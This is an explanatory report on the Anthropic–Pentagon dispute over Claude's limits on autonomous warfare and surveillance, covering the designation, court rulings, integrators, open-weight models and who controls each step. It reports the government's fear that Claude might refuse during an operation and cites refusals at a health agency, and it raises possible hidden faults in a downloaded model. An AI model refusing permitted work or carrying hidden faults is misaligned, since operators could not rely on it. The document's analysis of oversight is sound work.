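The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use".

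Amodei argued in emails to the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that, in making this second threat, Hegseth treated the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

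Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI signed its own agreement the same day.

Anthropic had upheld its limits by refusing to sign, which was the only way it could. Claude was still used in the war that followed. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in its bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". That use may have complied with both red lines if people made the final choice of targets.

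### The legal position

The government designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have reached opposite results. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, covers military purchases of sensitive information technology. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
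| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier pose a malicious threat? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because contract talks had failed |
| Position in late November 2026 | Set aside | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

Both courts considered whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude. The government dropped its claim that the company could alter a model already in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court thought it reasonable to fear that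 people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included the refusals at the public health agency.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

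Contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products in government work and stop if the department tells them to. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said on television on 20 November that the company was still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

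Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its limits or the Pentagon to accept them. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco, wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. A developer can still refuse a military use but does not yet know what the government may do in response.

### Who should decide what is allowed

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei accepts part of this argument, writing that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

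*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. A counter-drone crew with eight seconds to act would not have time to make that call. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

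In his television interview, Michael also objected that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, which makes Claude useless to suppliers that build weapons. These limits are much broader than the two in the court case, so he may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary terms rather than those it offered the Pentagon.

Developers reply that they know their models' weaknesses. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, not from doubts about the military's expertise. A model may not be reliable enough for a use that the law allows. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

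The government's response to Anthropic could also discourage safeguards elsewhere. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by 17 former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations. The officials warned that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation.

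The Pentagon's argument is strongest against limits that require a company's permission during an operation. It is weaker against limits that commanders know in advance, because they can plan around them or buy a different model. The developers' argument is most convincing on reliability, where they have evidence that the customer may lack, but they have no special authority to judge which lawful operations are right.

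Khlaaf criticizes both sides. She worries that private companies are setting limits in warfare that are a state's responsibility, and she wants independent risk assessments instead of the companies' own reports. The assessors would need the armed force to give them access to classified prompts and logs.

### The integrator

The integrator connects the model to other software and decides which functions it can call. The integrator can also see the harness, the permissions and often the logs. In the contest bid that included OpenAI's model, the integrators would have enforced the limit that kept the model to translation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that the Pentagon selected two companies working with OpenAI to compete. If one of them gave the model only a closed list of movement commands, the limit would hold whether or not OpenAI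 monitored the model's use.

But integrators work for the military and have little reason to enforce a developer's rules against their customer. In one disputed episode, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software vendor that supports the department. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, and the court found no action by Anthropic to stop the use. Michael still cited the remark as a reason for distrust. Steptoe reports that the appeals court counted the remark as evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. A developer may now hesitate to ask an integrator how the military is using its model, even when it has no other way to find out.

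### Open-weight models

The developer loses most of its controls when the customer can download the model. It cannot see prompts, update a classifier or close an account. It can publish a safer version, but the customer can keep the old one. The refusals trained into the model remain at first, but further training can weaken them.

OpenAI promised that any use of its open-weight model in the drone contest would follow its usage policies. To enforce this, it could write conditions into a contract with its partner, ask for logs or send staff to inspect the system. All of these require the partner's cooperation and, on a classified network, probably the Pentagon's too. If a contractor downloaded the model without telling OpenAI, the company might never find out.

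A downloaded copy also has none of the protections that OpenAI relies on in its classified agreement, such as the safety stack, unless someone adds them.

The developer's loss of control is an advantage for an armed force. The force can test one fixed version of the model, run it without an outside connection and know that the developer cannot withdraw it or refuse to renew access during a war. Some risk from the developer remains, because training could have left hidden faults in the downloaded model.

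### The military's own review

The armed force is best placed to see how a model is used, because it can read the prompts and logs, inspect the weapon and ask the commander what an attack was for. It also tests models before using them. According to the court record, the department and outside cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model with prompts that imitated real work, then compared the answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic did not supervise these tests.

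The weakness is that the military is checking itself, and the Government Accountability Office's survey suggests it does so unevenly. An internal review can also come too late to influence a decision. Department regulations required a risk assessment before a designation under section 3252, but Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation on a Friday, and the four-page memo justifying it was dated the following Monday. This was a purchasing decision, and the appeals court upheld the parallel designation, but weapons reviewers could face similar pressure to approve what a senior official has already announced.

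The table shows what each party can do at each step between a model and a weapon. The developer has the most influence at the beginning, and only the armed force can authorize an attack.

| Step | Developer with control of the servers | Developer of a downloaded model | Integrator | Armed force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Can refuse a customer or cut off access | Can withhold future models but not recall copies | Can choose another model | Can test, approve or ban the model |
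| Harness and tools | Can screen prompts and train the model to refuse | Can train the model to refuse, but users can retrain it | Chooses the functions the model can call | Can inspect the harness and set requirements |
| Connection to vehicles | Can prohibit it by contract | Needs a separate agreement with the user | Can leave the connection out | Can deny access to its vehicles |
| Live tracks | May see tracks that appear in prompts | Sees nothing unless the user shares it | Can limit which tracks reach the model | Grants or withholds the data |
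| Authority to task vehicles | May see the model's orders but not their effects | Sees nothing unless the user shares it | Can require a person's approval for each order | Issues and cancels credentials |
| Effector | Can end the contract if it discovers a forbidden use | Can act only under a separate agreement | Can refuse to connect a weapon | Decides which weapons to connect |
| Engagement authority | None | None | None | A commander grants or withholds it |
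| Arming and release | No direct control | No direct control | Can build in a separate lock | Controls the weapon and the people who operate it |
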